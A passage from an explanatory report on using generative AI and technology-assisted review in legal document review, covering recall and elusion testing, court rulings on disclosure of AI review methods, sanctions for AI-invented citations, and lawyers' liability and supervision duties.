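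The Minnesota trial gives some reason for optimism, since students who started with AI did at least as well without it later. They had instructions to read the sources, check the AI's summary against them and ask follow-up questions. They were also second- and third-year students with some legal training, and the experiment lasted about three hours. Schwarcz says it can't show what years of AI use do to a lawyer's skills, which he considers the biggest risk, and he is wary of letting first-year students use AI too early.

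The most worrying long-term figures come from a study, described in a column in The Spectator Australia, that followed more than 26,000 Chinese secondary pupils for 30 months. Pupils who used AI got homework scores 18% higher in about 30% less time, but their exam results began to slip within six months. After two years, their scores on the high-school entrance exam were down 24%. Pupils whose software can finish the whole assignment are in a very different position from lawyers who have to answer for the result. But a junior lawyer who clicks "accept" all day is doing something closer to that homework than to the Minnesota exercise.

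Practice with the software's failures may help lawyers learn to check its output. John and colleagues found that law students who had repeatedly met fabricated citations rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for students who had met none. These ratings are self-reported, and careful students may simply notice more fabrications. But a firm can easily provide this practice by giving juniors the seeded errors and showing them afterwards which ones they missed. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026), which reports a trial with 1,559 Pakistani judges, found that tailored training in an AI assistant made judges more likely to adopt it. Higher adoption doesn't show that they judged its answers well.

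A firm that wants juniors to keep learning from first-level review could have each one label 200 documents at the start of a case, before seeing the software's answers. A senior lawyer would label the same 200, and the two would discuss every disagreement. At a minute per document, the junior's reading would take less than three and a half hours. The senior lawyer's time costs the most, and a client may reasonably refuse to pay for it, so the firm would have to pay for it as part of training the lawyers it will need in ten years.

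## Testing whether the review is good enough

*Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review* (O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues, 2024) describes a 1985 experiment in which experienced searchers tried to find 75% of the relevant documents in a collection. They stopped when they thought they had succeeded, but they had found only 20%. People can't judge recall, the share of relevant documents found, by feel because they don't see the documents they missed. To estimate it, a firm has to sample the documents it is leaving out.

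### Planning the test

*Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, a 2026 law journal article by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, sets out a full procedure for testing whether a review is good enough. Three of the five authors work at Relativity, but the procedure works for any kind of review, including one done entirely by people.

Before the software runs, the firm writes down what result will be good enough. Ahmadia and colleagues reject the common idea that a review is complete once recall reaches 75% or 80%, because a major patent case may justify more effort than a routine employment dispute. The plan should also cover how much uncertainty is acceptable, who will label the sample, and what the firm will do if the review falls short. For a simple case, one page is enough. Ahmadia and colleagues advise caution about promising an opponent a particular figure, because collections are unpredictable.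 That is prudent, but a firm that lowers its target after a bad result should at least record why.

The firm then draws a random sample from the whole collection, including any documents that search terms removed or that people read and rejected. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticizes sellers for encouraging lawyers to test the TAR software but not keyword searches or human reading. If the search terms removed a fifth of the responsive documents, a test of the software alone can't reveal it.

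A lawyer who knows the case but didn't write the instructions should label the sample without seeing the software's answers. The sample shouldn't include documents the team used to improve the instructions, because the software will do unusually well on those.

Ahmadia and colleagues recommend a second pass in which the lawyer sees the software's answers, reconsiders every disagreement, and logs any changes. This can correct the lawyer's mistakes, but it has to cover disagreements in both directions, unlike the expert's second look in the Redgrave study. Counting the expert's ten changes to "responsive" would raise the generative tool's precision from 29% to 33% and its recall from 88% to 89%. A firm should therefore keep the scores from before and after the second pass.

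With generative AI, the firm can run this test on about 1,000 documents before it pays for the full run. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend testing again at the end in most cases, because new documents may have arrived and people may have overruled some of the software's labels.

### Calculating recall

Suppose the software flags 12,000 of 100,000 documents. A lawyer labels a random 400 of the flagged documents and agrees with 240, so precision is 60% and about 7,200 documents were flagged correctly. The lawyer also labels a random 1,500 of the 88,000 discarded documents and finds 15 that the review should have kept.

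- Elusion = 15 ÷ 1,500 = 1%
- Missed documents = 1% × 88,000 = 880
- Recall = 7,200 ÷ (7,200 + 880) = 89%

A different random sample of 1,500 might easily have contained 10 or 20 missed documents. The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of samples. For elusion, the interval is about 0.56% to 1.64%, or roughly 490 to 1,450 missed documents. The corresponding range for recall is about 83% to 94%.

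This review would comfortably meet a target of 80%. If the target were 85%, the estimate would pass but the bottom of the range would not, so the plan needs to specify which one must meet the target.

The 60% precision is also uncertain, with an interval of about 55% to 65%, but this matters much less. Combining the worst ends of both intervals still gives a recall of 82%. The estimate of missed documents is less certain because it depends on only 15 documents. If the lawyer labelled 6,000 discarded documents in total and found 60 relevant ones, the range for recall would narrow to 86% to 91%. At a minute per document, the extra labelling would take 75 hours, which many cases won't justify.

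Lawyers often quote 385 as the sample size that gives a margin of error of five percentage points. Ahmadia and colleagues point out that measuring recall this precisely takes 385 responsive documents. About 8% of this collection is responsive, so a lawyer would have to label roughly 4,800 documents to find that many. If only 2% were responsive, it would take about 19,000. These figures are cautious because they assume a recall of about 50%, and a smaller sample is enough when recall is high.

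The result also depends on who labelled the sample, since competent lawyers disagree about responsiveness. Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* that recall estimates are most useful for comparing methods. A firm can have a second lawyer label the same sample for comparison. If that lawyer finds only 75% of the documents the first one considered responsive, software that finds 89% has done well.

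### What a low elusion rate can hide

Elusion is a share of the discarded documents, not of the responsive ones, so the same elusion rate can occur at very different levels of recall. In each row of this table, the collection has 100,000 documents, precision is 60% and elusion is 1%.

| Flagged | Correctly flagged | Missed | Richness | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | 7,200 | 880 | 8.1% | 89% |
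| 2,000 | 1,200 | 980 | 2.2% | 55% |
| 500 | 300 | 995 | 1.3% | 23% |

The number of missed documents hardly changes, but in the last row it is more than three times the number found. A lawyer who assumed that 1% elusion meant 99% recall would greatly overestimate recall.

Low richness also makes recall harder to measure. In an example from Ahmadia and colleagues, about 10,000 of 500,000 documents are responsive. A lawyer labels 1,500 discarded documents and finds ten responsive ones, an elusion of 0.67%. Recall is about 67%, with an interval of 41% to 83%. Even this interval is too narrow, because it treats the 10,000 as exact when that figure also came from a sample. Ahmadia and colleagues reasonably attribute the wide range to the collection and not to a flaw in the method, but a review that may have found only 41% of the responsive documents hasn't been shown to be good enough.

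A review may still have missed responsive documents even if a sample of the discarded ones contains none. Suppose a lawyer reads 300 discarded documents and none is responsive. If 1% of all the discarded documents were responsive, the chance of finding none in the sample would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The firm can therefore be 95% confident that elusion is no higher than about 1%. A shortcut called the Rule of Three gives the same limit by dividing 3 by the sample size.

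But elusion is 1% in every row of the table, so a clean sample of 300 is just about compatible with a recall of 89%, 55% or 23%. In the last collection, the lawyer would need a clean sample of 3,000 to lower the limit on elusion to 0.1%, which would mean a recall of at least 75%.

### How a review with 64% recall scored 100%

In the Redgrave study, the software reported 100% recall for the active-learning team because the team's check covered only some of the documents it had left out. The team sampled the 10,595 documents that the software had set aside and found none that were responsive, but it did not sample the documents that reviewers had read and rejected.

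The expert's sample, by contrast, came from the whole collection. The published recall figures, including Cormack and Grossman's 97.2% for the software alone, imply that its 73 responsive documents were in these groups:

| What happened to the document | Responsive documents in the expert's sample |
|---|---|
| A reviewer read it and accepted it | 47 |
| A reviewer read it and rejected it | About 24 |
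| The software set it aside | About 2 |

The check could not have found the 24 documents that reviewers had rejected, however large its sample. Redgrave's paper calls the 100% figure accurate for the documents the software had set aside. Even for those, the figure is slightly too high, since two documents in the expert's sample would represent about 90 in the collection, though an estimate based on only two documents is very uncertain.

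*The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, from ACEDS, a professional association for e-discovery specialists, quotes Redgrave's explanation and illustrates the same problem with a hypothetical review of five million documents.

| Group | Documents | Sample | Responsive in sample | Estimated responsive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read and accepted | 250,000 | 500 | 450 | 225,000 |
| Read and rejected | 750,000 | 500 | 200 | 300,000 |
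| Never read | 4,000,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 80,000 |

Sampling only the unread documents means assuming that all 250,000 accepted documents are responsive and that none of the rejected ones are. This gives a recall of 76% (250,000 ÷ 330,000). Sampling the accepted, rejected and unread documents gives a recall of 37% (225,000 ÷ 605,000).

Douglas Forrest, who wrote the article, advises plaintiffs' lawyers, who usually want the other side to produce more documents. His example is also extreme. It assumes that 40% of the rejected documents were responsive, compared with about 4% in the Redgrave study. But even 4% was enough to reduce recall to 64% in that study, because the reviewers had rejected so many documents.

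In the worked example, the 88,000 discarded documents must therefore include every document the firm isn't producing as responsive, whether software or a person rejected it.

### The 2024 validation study

O'Halloran and colleagues, including Cormack and Grossman, tested the same kind of check in a real Irish lawsuit, a claim for about $1 billion over the accounts of a failed insurance company. Ten barristers reviewed 169,000 documents on ten topics, using both Cormack and Grossman's continuous active learning and a leading commercial tool, unnamed in the study.

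An independent reviewer then labelled a sample without knowing the earlier decisions. The sample included up to 400 documents from each of ten groups, such as those that only one of the reviews had found, and 1,600 that neither had reached. For the commercial tool, the researchers also estimated recall using its provider's recommended method, which samples only unread documents. The original barristers labelled that sample first, and an independent reviewer labelled it again.

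The lawsuit settled before the work was finished, so only six topics have all three estimates of the commercial tool's recall.

| Topic | Unread documents only, original barristers | Unread documents only, independent reviewer | All groups, independent reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 94% | 65% |
| 3 | 89% | 98% | 69% |
| 4 | 40% | 54% | 54% |
| 5 | 40% | 32% | 24% |
| 7 | 67% | 93% | 42% |
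| 9 | 91% | 40% | 55% |

With the original barristers' labels, the provider's check gave a figure 16 to 36 points higher than the full sample did on five of the six topics, and 14 points lower on topic 4.

There seem to be two separate problems. On topics 1, 3 and 7, an independent reviewer labelled the unread documents and recall still came out at 93% or more. Changing the labeller couldn't correct the estimate there, because the sample left out all the documents the barristers had read and rejected. On topic 9, changing the labeller cut the recall estimate from 91% to 40%. If the sample had the typical 2,395 documents, that fall means the barristers marked about 2 of them relevant and the independent reviewer marked about 24.

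Topic 10 has no full sample, but the gap was even larger, with 89% from the original barristers and 15% from the independent reviewer. The 89% implies about 9,000 relevant documents in the whole collection. Barristers using the other tool had already marked about 23,500 as relevant, so the 89% was almost certainly much too high.

Harbison, Grossman and colleagues offer an explanation from the same lawsuit in *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project*. Reviewers who label the unread documents at the end have an incentive to find few relevant ones, because that makes their recall look better, so they apply a stricter standard than before, consciously or not. A firm can reduce this bias by mixing the sample into ordinary batches, so that reviewers don't know which documents are part of the test. Cormack and colleagues similarly propose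 building blind labelling into the review itself.

The study also compared the two tools, and continuous active learning had higher recall on all six topics. The inventors of continuous active learning helped write the study, and the team wanted to convince the court that the tool was good enough to use. The full-sample figures depend on one person's labels, and the published formula doesn't make clear how the researchers weighted groups of very different sizes.

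The evidence is against relying on a sample of unread documents alone, especially if the original reviewers label the sample. O'Halloran and colleagues conclude that lawyers should stop using elusion tests, but that goes further than necessary, because any estimate of recall requires a sample of the discarded documents.

### One faulty instruction, repeated

Two reviews with the same recall can do very different amounts of damage, depending on which documents they miss. Suppose the pump maker's files contain 200 emails from Hull about the leaking seal. Human reviewers who miss one responsive document in five at random would still produce about 160 of them, and the dairy would learn about the leak. Software instructed to accept only documents that name the Model 7 could discard all 200, because the engineers call the pump "the Hull unit". Its overall recall could still be 89%, because the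 emails are only about 2.5% of the 8,080 responsive documents in the worked example.

Human mistakes aren't always scattered, though. Harbison and colleagues describe four barristers who reviewed the same topic in parallel. By their 35th batches, they were marking 3%, 25%, 59% and 100% of documents relevant. The fourth had gradually adopted a much broader definition of relevance than the others and kept marking documents relevant long after they had finished. When two barristers labelled the same documents as a check, agreement ranged from 56% to 97%, depending on the topic.

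Because the barristers disagreed, the team at least knew something might be wrong, and a firm in that position can recheck one person's batches. When the same software reads every document with the same instructions, there is no colleague whose different results would reveal a mistake.

The lawyer should therefore read the missed documents as well as count them. If 12 of the 15 in the sample came from Hull, those 12 errors probably have a common cause. The software's stated reasons may help identify it, although Ahmadia and colleagues warn that such explanations don't always reflect how the model reached its answer.

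A random sample can still miss a small cluster entirely. If a faulty instruction leaves 60 important emails among the 88,000 discarded documents, a sample of 1,500 has a 36% chance of containing none of them. The firm should also search the discarded documents for key names and places. A search for the outside lawyers' addresses would have exposed Arena's faulty privilege filter. The firm can also check that the software flagged the important documents the lawyers already know about, and sample each office or file type separately.

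### Retesting after a correction or a change

After correcting the instructions, the firm needs to test them on a fresh sample. If the lawyers rewrite the instructions to catch the 15 missed documents and then test them on the same 1,500, the software may well find all 15. Recall would appear to be 100%, but the firm would have learned almost nothing about the other 865 or so documents that the software missed.

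Testing a review repeatedly until it passes makes it more likely that an inadequate review will pass by luck. If such a review has a 20% chance of passing each test, it has a 49% chance of passing at least one of three. The firm should therefore keep the results of every attempt and use a larger sample for the last one. Ahmadia and colleagues think a production that failed, was corrected and then passed may be easier to defend than one that nobody tested.

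A test result applies only to the model, instructions and document collection used in the test. When one of these changes, the firm has to decide how much of the test to repeat.

| What changed | What to test |
|---|---|
| The model or its version | Run it on a blind-labelled sample that nobody used to write the instructions, then read some of the documents whose labels changed |
| The instructions | Rerun the collection and label a fresh random sample |
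| The definition of "responsive" | Relabel the sample before testing anything, because the old reference answers no longer apply |
| The documents, such as emails from another office | Label a random sample of the new documents and calculate their results separately |
| People overruled some of the software's labels | Sample the documents the firm will produce and everything it is leaving out |

A newer or more expensive model still needs to be tested. In DecoverAI's comparison of nine models, reported by ComplexDiscovery, the most expensive one finished next to last. The cheapest cost 68 times less and scored only 0.075 below the leader on F1, a measure that combines recall and precision. The test was small, but its results don't support relying on price.

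A test result may not hold for new documents, even if the software hasn't changed. The 89% in the worked example wouldn't apply to 20,000 emails that arrive later from a Polish office, where people may write in another language and use other names for the pump. These emails need their own sample because they could be too small a part of the final collection to affect the overall figure much.

### What to record

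Ahmadia and colleagues recommend that the firm keep its original plan and record which documents it tested, how it chose the sample, and how large the sample was. The firm should also record who labelled the sample, their qualifications, and the definition they used. The results should include raw counts as well as percentages, so that someone else can redo the arithmetic. If the review failed its first test, the record should show what the firm changed and the result of the next test.

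For a software review, the firm should also save the exact instructions, the model's name and version, the date of each run, and a list of files the software couldn't process. It should keep the software's original labels separate from any later human changes, so that people can tell whether a missing document was the software's mistake or a reviewer's. The firm will need these records to answer any challenge, regardless of how much of them an opponent may see.

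It can be hard to find out later which version of a model labelled a document, because the provider may replace the model during a review that lasts several months. The firm should ask for advance notice of changes and check the version before each run. If the version changes halfway through, the firm can then test the documents labelled by each version separately.

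## Explaining machine review to courts and opponents

After testing a review, a firm knows roughly how many responsive documents it missed. The other side sees only the documents it receives, so it may ask how the software chose them. The firm's lawyer also has to sign off on them, even if nobody read most of the collection.

### What the lawyer signs for

Part (g) of *Rule 26. Duty to Disclose; General Provisions Governing Discovery*, one of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, requires a lawyer to sign every discovery response in American federal courts. The signature certifies that the response follows the rules and has no improper purpose, to the best of the lawyer's knowledge "formed after a reasonable inquiry". The rule sets a stricter standard of "complete and correct" for disclosures, which are the basic information each side must volunteer, such as the names of its witnesses.

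Some plaintiffs' lawyers have argued that the stricter standard also covers document productions. McConnell (2019) rejects this on a blog about defending drug and device makers, and the rule's wording supports him. The lawyer therefore certifies that the search was reasonable, so a recall of 89% doesn't make the signature false.

Carlton Fields' *The Role of Rule 26(g) in E-Discovery* describes a case, *Branhaven*, in which a plaintiff's lawyer signed a response offering documents without having searched the email servers, which the plaintiff had not yet obtained access to. The court made the lawyer and the client jointly liable for some of the other side's costs.

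Rule 26(g) requires lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry, but it has never required them to read every document, as ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* points out. When people read only a fraction of the collection, that inquiry consists mostly of writing the software's instructions, sampling the results and keeping records of both. A lawyer who can't explain that work will have trouble defending their signature on the discovery response.

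In England and Wales, the Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction 57AD* governs disclosure in the Business and Property Courts, which hear most large commercial cases. Each side must disclose the documents it knows to be harmful to its own case. If the court orders a search, the party must carry it out responsibly and conscientiously, then sign a certificate. B P Collins' *How technology assisted review is helping parties to work smarter* notes that lawyers must also cooperate to promote the "reliable, efficient and cost-effective conduct of disclosure", including through technology. An English firm that discusses its software with the other side is therefore fulfilling this duty.

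A group led by judges is considering how to simplify these rules and make more room for new technology, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Disclosure Review Working Group considering simplification of Practice Direction 57AD*.

### How courts came to accept TAR

In 2012 Andrew Peck, then a magistrate judge in New York, became the first judge to approve technology-assisted review (TAR), in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis*. He allowed it in suitable large cases if the lawyers used a reasonable process with proper quality checks. He wrote that lawyers no longer had to worry about being the "guinea pig", as quoted in the New York Law Journal's *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (2026). In 2015, in *Rio Tinto v. Vale*, he called it "black letter law" that courts would let a producing party use TAR. In 2016 he left the choice of review method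 to the producing party.

Those decisions didn't settle how much the producing party has to reveal. According to *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026), Peck noted in *Rio Tinto* that courts were split on this where the two sides hadn't agreed.

### Schulte v. LinkedIn

LinkedIn's paying subscribers are suing the company in a California federal court, alleging that it monopolised its market and overcharged them. An order in the case required each side to say whether it would use technology-assisted review to filter out non-responsive documents. In May 2026 LinkedIn disclosed 25 search strings and said it would run Relativity's aiR for Review on the 204,444 documents they found. When the subscribers asked for more detail, LinkedIn said that the tool had no training set and would make the final decisions on responsiveness, and that people would check samples from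 each category.

The subscribers asked Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler to ban the search terms and to order LinkedIn to run the tool on all of 19 employees' files. They also asked for LinkedIn's elusion estimates, its error rate and the number of people checking the results. Beeler refused all these requests on June 30.

The subscribers argued that the search terms would remove responsive documents before the tool reviewed them. The losses from the two steps do compound, but the subscribers never showed that any of the 25 search strings was too narrow. Beeler wrote that their concern "might be warranted" if they had, according to eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant's Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026). She also weighed the cost, because two employees' files alone came to about 800 gigabytes. She ordered the two sides to discuss the search terms and allowed the subscribers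 to return to court if they couldn't agree.

Beeler treated the request for metrics as "discovery on discovery", an inquiry into how the other side searched rather than the facts of the case. Courts generally refuse such requests unless the requesting party can point to a specific deficiency in what it received. LinkedIn had already disclosed more than the earlier order required, and the only deficiency the subscribers identified was the number of documents in the review.

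In *Court greenlights generative AI for document review*, Peck (2026) calls this the first federal decision to accept generative AI for final responsiveness decisions. But he acknowledges that nobody challenged that use, so Beeler didn't have to decide whether it was proper. She also didn't decide whether the tool was accurate or whether LinkedIn would have to hand over its instructions if asked, and her order doesn't bind other courts.

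The decision also creates a problem for opponents. As ComplexDiscovery notes, only the producing party has the data needed to measure elusion, yet the opponent must find a gap in the production before it can see the result. Sometimes an opponent can find one using its own records. The dairy suing the pump maker has copies of the emails it exchanged with the maker's engineers, and if several relevant ones are missing from the production, it can show a judge a specific deficiency. But it has no copy of the engineer's internal email about the weeping seal, which matters more.

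### FTC v. Uber

Two days after Beeler signed her order, Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson in the same district gave one party information about its opponent's review. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer law, was suing Uber. Uber was using the older kind of TAR, which learns from reviewers' decisions. It had produced about 18,000 documents from employees' files and said it was a quarter of the way through. The FTC projected a total of 72,000, which it called "shockingly low". Uber replied that the estimate had left out Slack messages and that the total would be nearer 156,000.

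eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court* (2026) quotes Hixson's reasons at length. The FTC wanted him to raise Uber's recall target from 75% to 85%. He refused because the production deadline was 11 days away, so he didn't decide whether 75% was enough. But he ordered Uber to hand over a random 300 non-privileged documents that its reviewers had marked non-responsive in the first training set.

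Uber's reviewers had been marking about 10% of documents responsive. Uber attributed this to its broad search terms, while the FTC suspected that the reviewers were defining "responsive" too narrowly. Hixson saw no way to settle this without data. Uber also argued that its training documents were work product because they would reveal its lawyers' thinking. Hixson answered that the documents marked responsive would then be work product too, and no review would ever lead to a production.

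A sample of 300 can be quite informative here. If the FTC found no responsive documents in it, then by the Rule of Three no more than about 1% of the rejected documents would be responsive, and the reviewers would have recognised at least 92% of the responsive documents they read (10 ÷ 10.9). If the FTC found 15, the estimate would be 69% (10 ÷ 14.5), with a range of roughly 58% to 80%. Both calculations assume that the reviewers were right about the documents they accepted.

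The two decisions are hard to reconcile on the facts, since both requests rested largely on a number that looked wrong. Berman and colleagues stress that LinkedIn had an agreed order that set out what it had to disclose. The FTC also asked for a small sample, which was cheaper to provide and better suited to testing its suspicion that people had misjudged particular documents. An opponent who doubts a review would do well to ask for the same instead of a full set of metrics.

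Nobody asked Hixson about generative AI, and a tool like LinkedIn's has no training set to sample. The nearest equivalents are the documents the tool rejected and those that lawyers labelled while testing its instructions. Neither judge decided whether an opponent can see these documents.

### Gormsen v Meta

The main British decision came earlier, in December 2025, from a specialist court with its own disclosure rules. In the Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Dr Liza Lovdahl Gormsen v Meta Platforms, Inc. and Others* (2025), Gormsen represents about 46.6 million Facebook users in a claim worth roughly £3 billion. Meta objected that her requests for documents would take too much work. Her side replied that generative AI could reduce the work, and a consultant described how a firm could use aiR for Review:

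| The tool's score | What people then do |
|---|---|
| 0: error or not reviewed | Read every document |
| 1: not relevant | Make limited quality checks |
| 2: borderline | Read in an order set by active learning until few relevant documents are likely to remain |
| 3 or 4: relevant or very relevant | Read every document, at least for privilege |

Meta preferred search terms followed by active learning. Its technology witness said aiR could process only about 250,000 documents per run, so Meta would have to split the collection. Another witness called a review led by generative AI "experimental".

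The Tribunal found Meta's plan workable but declined to require any particular tool. It disagreed that using AI to assist human reviewers was experimental, though it recognised the concern about scale. It also accepted that cheaper review affects how much disclosure is proportionate. But the lower cost didn't fully resolve Meta's objection, because some documents don't suit AI review and people still have to do a lot of the work.

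ComplexDiscovery describes the ruling as a step short of *Schulte* because nobody asked the Tribunal to approve a review in which software makes the final decisions. That description is accurate for the documents marked relevant, which people would read. The two workflows are much closer for the documents marked not relevant, because people would check only some of them in either one. An opponent worried about missing evidence therefore has similar grounds for concern in both cases.

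The Tribunal was more demanding about supervision. Meta's law firm had to put one solicitor in charge of disclosure, and the Tribunal suggested choosing someone outside the team running the case who could challenge that team. It also expected quality checks and a log of what each reviewer had done. That solicitor and someone from Meta had to sign statements of truth. The Tribunal also suggested a written protocol for the reviewers, which Meta didn't have to disclose but had to be ready to if the Tribunal asked. The two sides had to raise disagreements about search terms within weeks, because the Tribunal had seen late changes lead to duplicated work.

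Berger, in *AI-Assisted Disclosure*, knows of no other judgment in England and Wales on generative AI in disclosure.

### How much should the other side see?

A week after *Schulte*, another magistrate judge in the same district approved an agreement in *James v. Cerebras* that gave the receiving party far more than Beeler was willing to order. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) sets out the agreement's terms, and ACEDS's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) compares the two cases.

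| | *Schulte* | *Cerebras* |
|---|---|---|
| The tool | LinkedIn named it | Name, version and where it runs |
| The instructions | Subscribers didn't request them | All of them, with any change disclosed within three business days |
| Elusion | Judge refused | Estimate from a sample, expected to be no more than 3% |
| Search terms | LinkedIn disclosed them | Receiving party can also sample the documents they exclude |

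ACEDS concludes that a party who wants this information should negotiate for it at the start of the case. That is sound advice, but it doesn't settle what a producing party should agree to.

The hardest decision is whether to share the software's instructions. Berman and colleagues compare them to the protocol for human reviewers, which courts generally protect as work product, and advise lawyers to label them as work product too. Instructions can reveal which facts worry the lawyers most, and an opponent may want to argue about every sentence. But an opponent may also notice a mistake that the firm can't. For example, if the pump maker's instructions left out the name "the Hull unit", the dairy might notice. The firm can get much of this benefit by sharing its definition of "responsive" and its list of names while keeping its analysis of the case private.

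Instructions to AI tools get less protection from disclosure when an expert witness writes them. In May 2026 a Connecticut federal court ordered an environmental group suing Shell to produce the prompts its expert had used to select documents from Shell's production. The court considered this selection part of the expert's method, which the other side is entitled to examine, according to Arnold & Porter's *Court Rules Expert's AI Prompts Are Fair Game Under Rule 26* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness's AI Prompts* (2026) reports that the order is on hold while the group contests it. The order doesn't mean that lawyers must hand over their own instructions for a responsiveness review, since they aren't giving evidence.

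The argument for disclosing metrics is that a general assurance about quality control is worth little. In the Redgrave study, for example, the active-learning team's check showed 100% recall when the true figure was about 64%. Producing parties can fairly answer that nobody routinely discloses the error rates of contract lawyers, so a special rule for software would discourage firms from using it, even where it is more accurate. Firms may also test less if they have to reveal every bad result.

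When parties agree to exchange metrics, a target for recall would protect the receiving party better than a limit like the 3% in *Cerebras*. In the earlier example, where the software flagged 12,000 of 100,000 documents with 60% precision, that limit would allow recall as low as 73%. If the software had flagged only 2,000 documents with the same precision, the limit would allow recall as low as 29%.

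For each document, aiR for Review generates an explanation of its score and counterarguments to its conclusion. A newer problem is whether courts will order parties to disclose this text, which Berman and colleagues say remains to be seen. Lawyers don't write it, so the case for protecting it may be weaker than for the instructions. But disclosing it would often reveal the contents of non-responsive documents, which the opponent normally has no right to see. A sample like Uber's also reveals non-responsive documents, but it is limited to 300 documents and lets the opponent judge them directly rather than rely on generated explanations.

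Companies under investigation may have less choice about explaining their review. Holland & Knight report that prosecutors often ask for details of a company's review protocol and sometimes insist that the company use generative AI before applying any search terms. A company hoping for leniency may be unwise to object that courts disfavour "discovery on discovery", or inquiries into how a party searched for and produced its documents.

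### Sanctions for invented citations

Courts have been much harsher when lawyers file AI-generated text without checking it. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports a 2026 case in which a federal judge in Massachusetts found inaccurate and fictitious citations in three filings. The judge barred the lawyer from representing the plaintiffs and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's legal costs. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware magistrate judge found three lawyers had broken professional rules over invented authorities in one brief. Two received $3,000 sanctions. The third had been sent the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors.

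These lawyers didn't look up the cases they cited, which would have taken a few minutes. No firm can check a million emails as thoroughly, and none of the judges in the disclosure cases asked for that. The sanctions still matter for document review because they show that judges hold lawyers responsible for the software's mistakes in what they file. Before signing, a firm can take a comparable precaution by reading a proper sample of the documents the software rejected. The firm has to do this itself because an opponent can't check emails it never received, as it could a false citation.

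## Responsibility to the client

A missed clause can cost the client money even if it never leads to a court case, and the client will want to know who will cover the loss.

### Who answers for one missed clause

Suppose that, in the purchase of the shop chain, the software reports that the warehouse lease doesn't require the landlord's consent. It read the lease but not the amendment, which the seller had saved as a separate file. An associate accepts the answer without opening either document. A partner signs a report telling the buyer that no consent is needed, and the buyer completes the purchase. The landlord then ends the lease, and the buyer loses $2 million.

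| Who | What went wrong | Who can hold them to account |
|---|---|---|
| Software provider | Its tool gave a wrong answer | The firm, within the limits of their contract |
| Associate | Approved the answer without reading the lease | The firm, and the regulator if the lapse is serious |
| Partner | Signed the report without arranging a proper check | The firm and the regulator |
| Firm | Gave wrong advice | The client |

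The client hired the firm, so the client can claim against it without first working out who was most to blame. Employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence, including the associate's. They aren't liable for software in the same way, because it isn't a person. The law firm DAC Beachcroft draws this point from *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a July 2026 statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which explains how English law applies to new technology. The statement doesn't bind courts, but Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI* reports that English judges have adopted the group's earlier statements.

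DAC Beachcroft concludes that liability stays with the user of the software, but the client will not always win. CMS's *UKJT consultation*, on the draft statement, explains that losses usually stay with whoever suffered them unless someone was negligent or promised a result. The client therefore has to show that somebody at the firm was careless in choosing, testing or checking the software, not just that it gave a wrong answer. That is easy here, because the associate opened neither document. It would be much harder if the firm had tested the software well, read the most important leases, and still missed a clause in a small shop's lease.

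### Competence and supervision

The best-known American guidance is Formal Opinion 512, which the ethics committee of the American Bar Association (ABA) issued in July 2024. It is advisory, since each state sets its own binding rules. Under the opinion, lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what a tool can and can't do, and the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. One of its examples closely resembles the lease review. A lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts may not have to read them all if they have already tested the tool on a smaller set and found its summaries accurate.

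This is useful support for sampling only if the test resembles the job. A test on 50 leases without amendments doesn't show how the software would handle the warehouse lease. A test also goes out of date, and the State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tells lawyers to reassess a system periodically because updates can change it.

The California guidance is stricter about checking. It makes lawyers responsible for "reviewing and approving all outputs", which include a report that a lease has no consent clause. The guidance also ties checking to the skill reasonably necessary for the work, so it probably doesn't require lawyers to read every such lease in full, which would lose much of the time saved. But a client's lawyer would certainly quote the word "all" to argue that it does.

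California may soon add similar language to its binding rules. The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would add a comment requiring professional judgment about "all aspects" of AI use. In *Supplemental Public Comment*, Morris (2026) asks the State Bar to focus on what is material and to state that checking should be proportionate to the risk. That would suit high-volume review better, since a lawyer could read the warehouse lease in full and sample the rest without wondering whether this breaks a rule. The latest public consultation closed on August 6, 2026.

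Other states mostly apply their existing rules. The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use Best Practices Under Existing Professional Conduct Rules*, for example, concludes that AI creates no new ethical duties and that the old ones apply to firms of every size.

Supervision is a separate duty. Opinion 512 calls for managing lawyers to set clear policies on AI and train their staff. The partner in the example would have to explain why nobody told the associate to look for amendments. The associate can't simply blame the partner, though, because the California guidance requires junior lawyers to judge for themselves whether a supervisor's instructions on AI are consistent with their professional duties.

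In England and Wales, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) issued a warning notice, *Misuse of AI*, in August 2026. It says that using AI "does not diminish or transfer" solicitors' responsibilities, and that ignoring the notice could lead to disciplinary action. The notice calls for a proportionate, risk-based approach and doesn't require solicitors to read everything. It focuses mainly on false citations and breaches of confidentiality. New Law Journal reports that the Law Society, which represents solicitors, welcomed the notice. The Law Society's *Generative AI* is an introductory guide, particularly for smaller firms, and doesn't offer legal advice.

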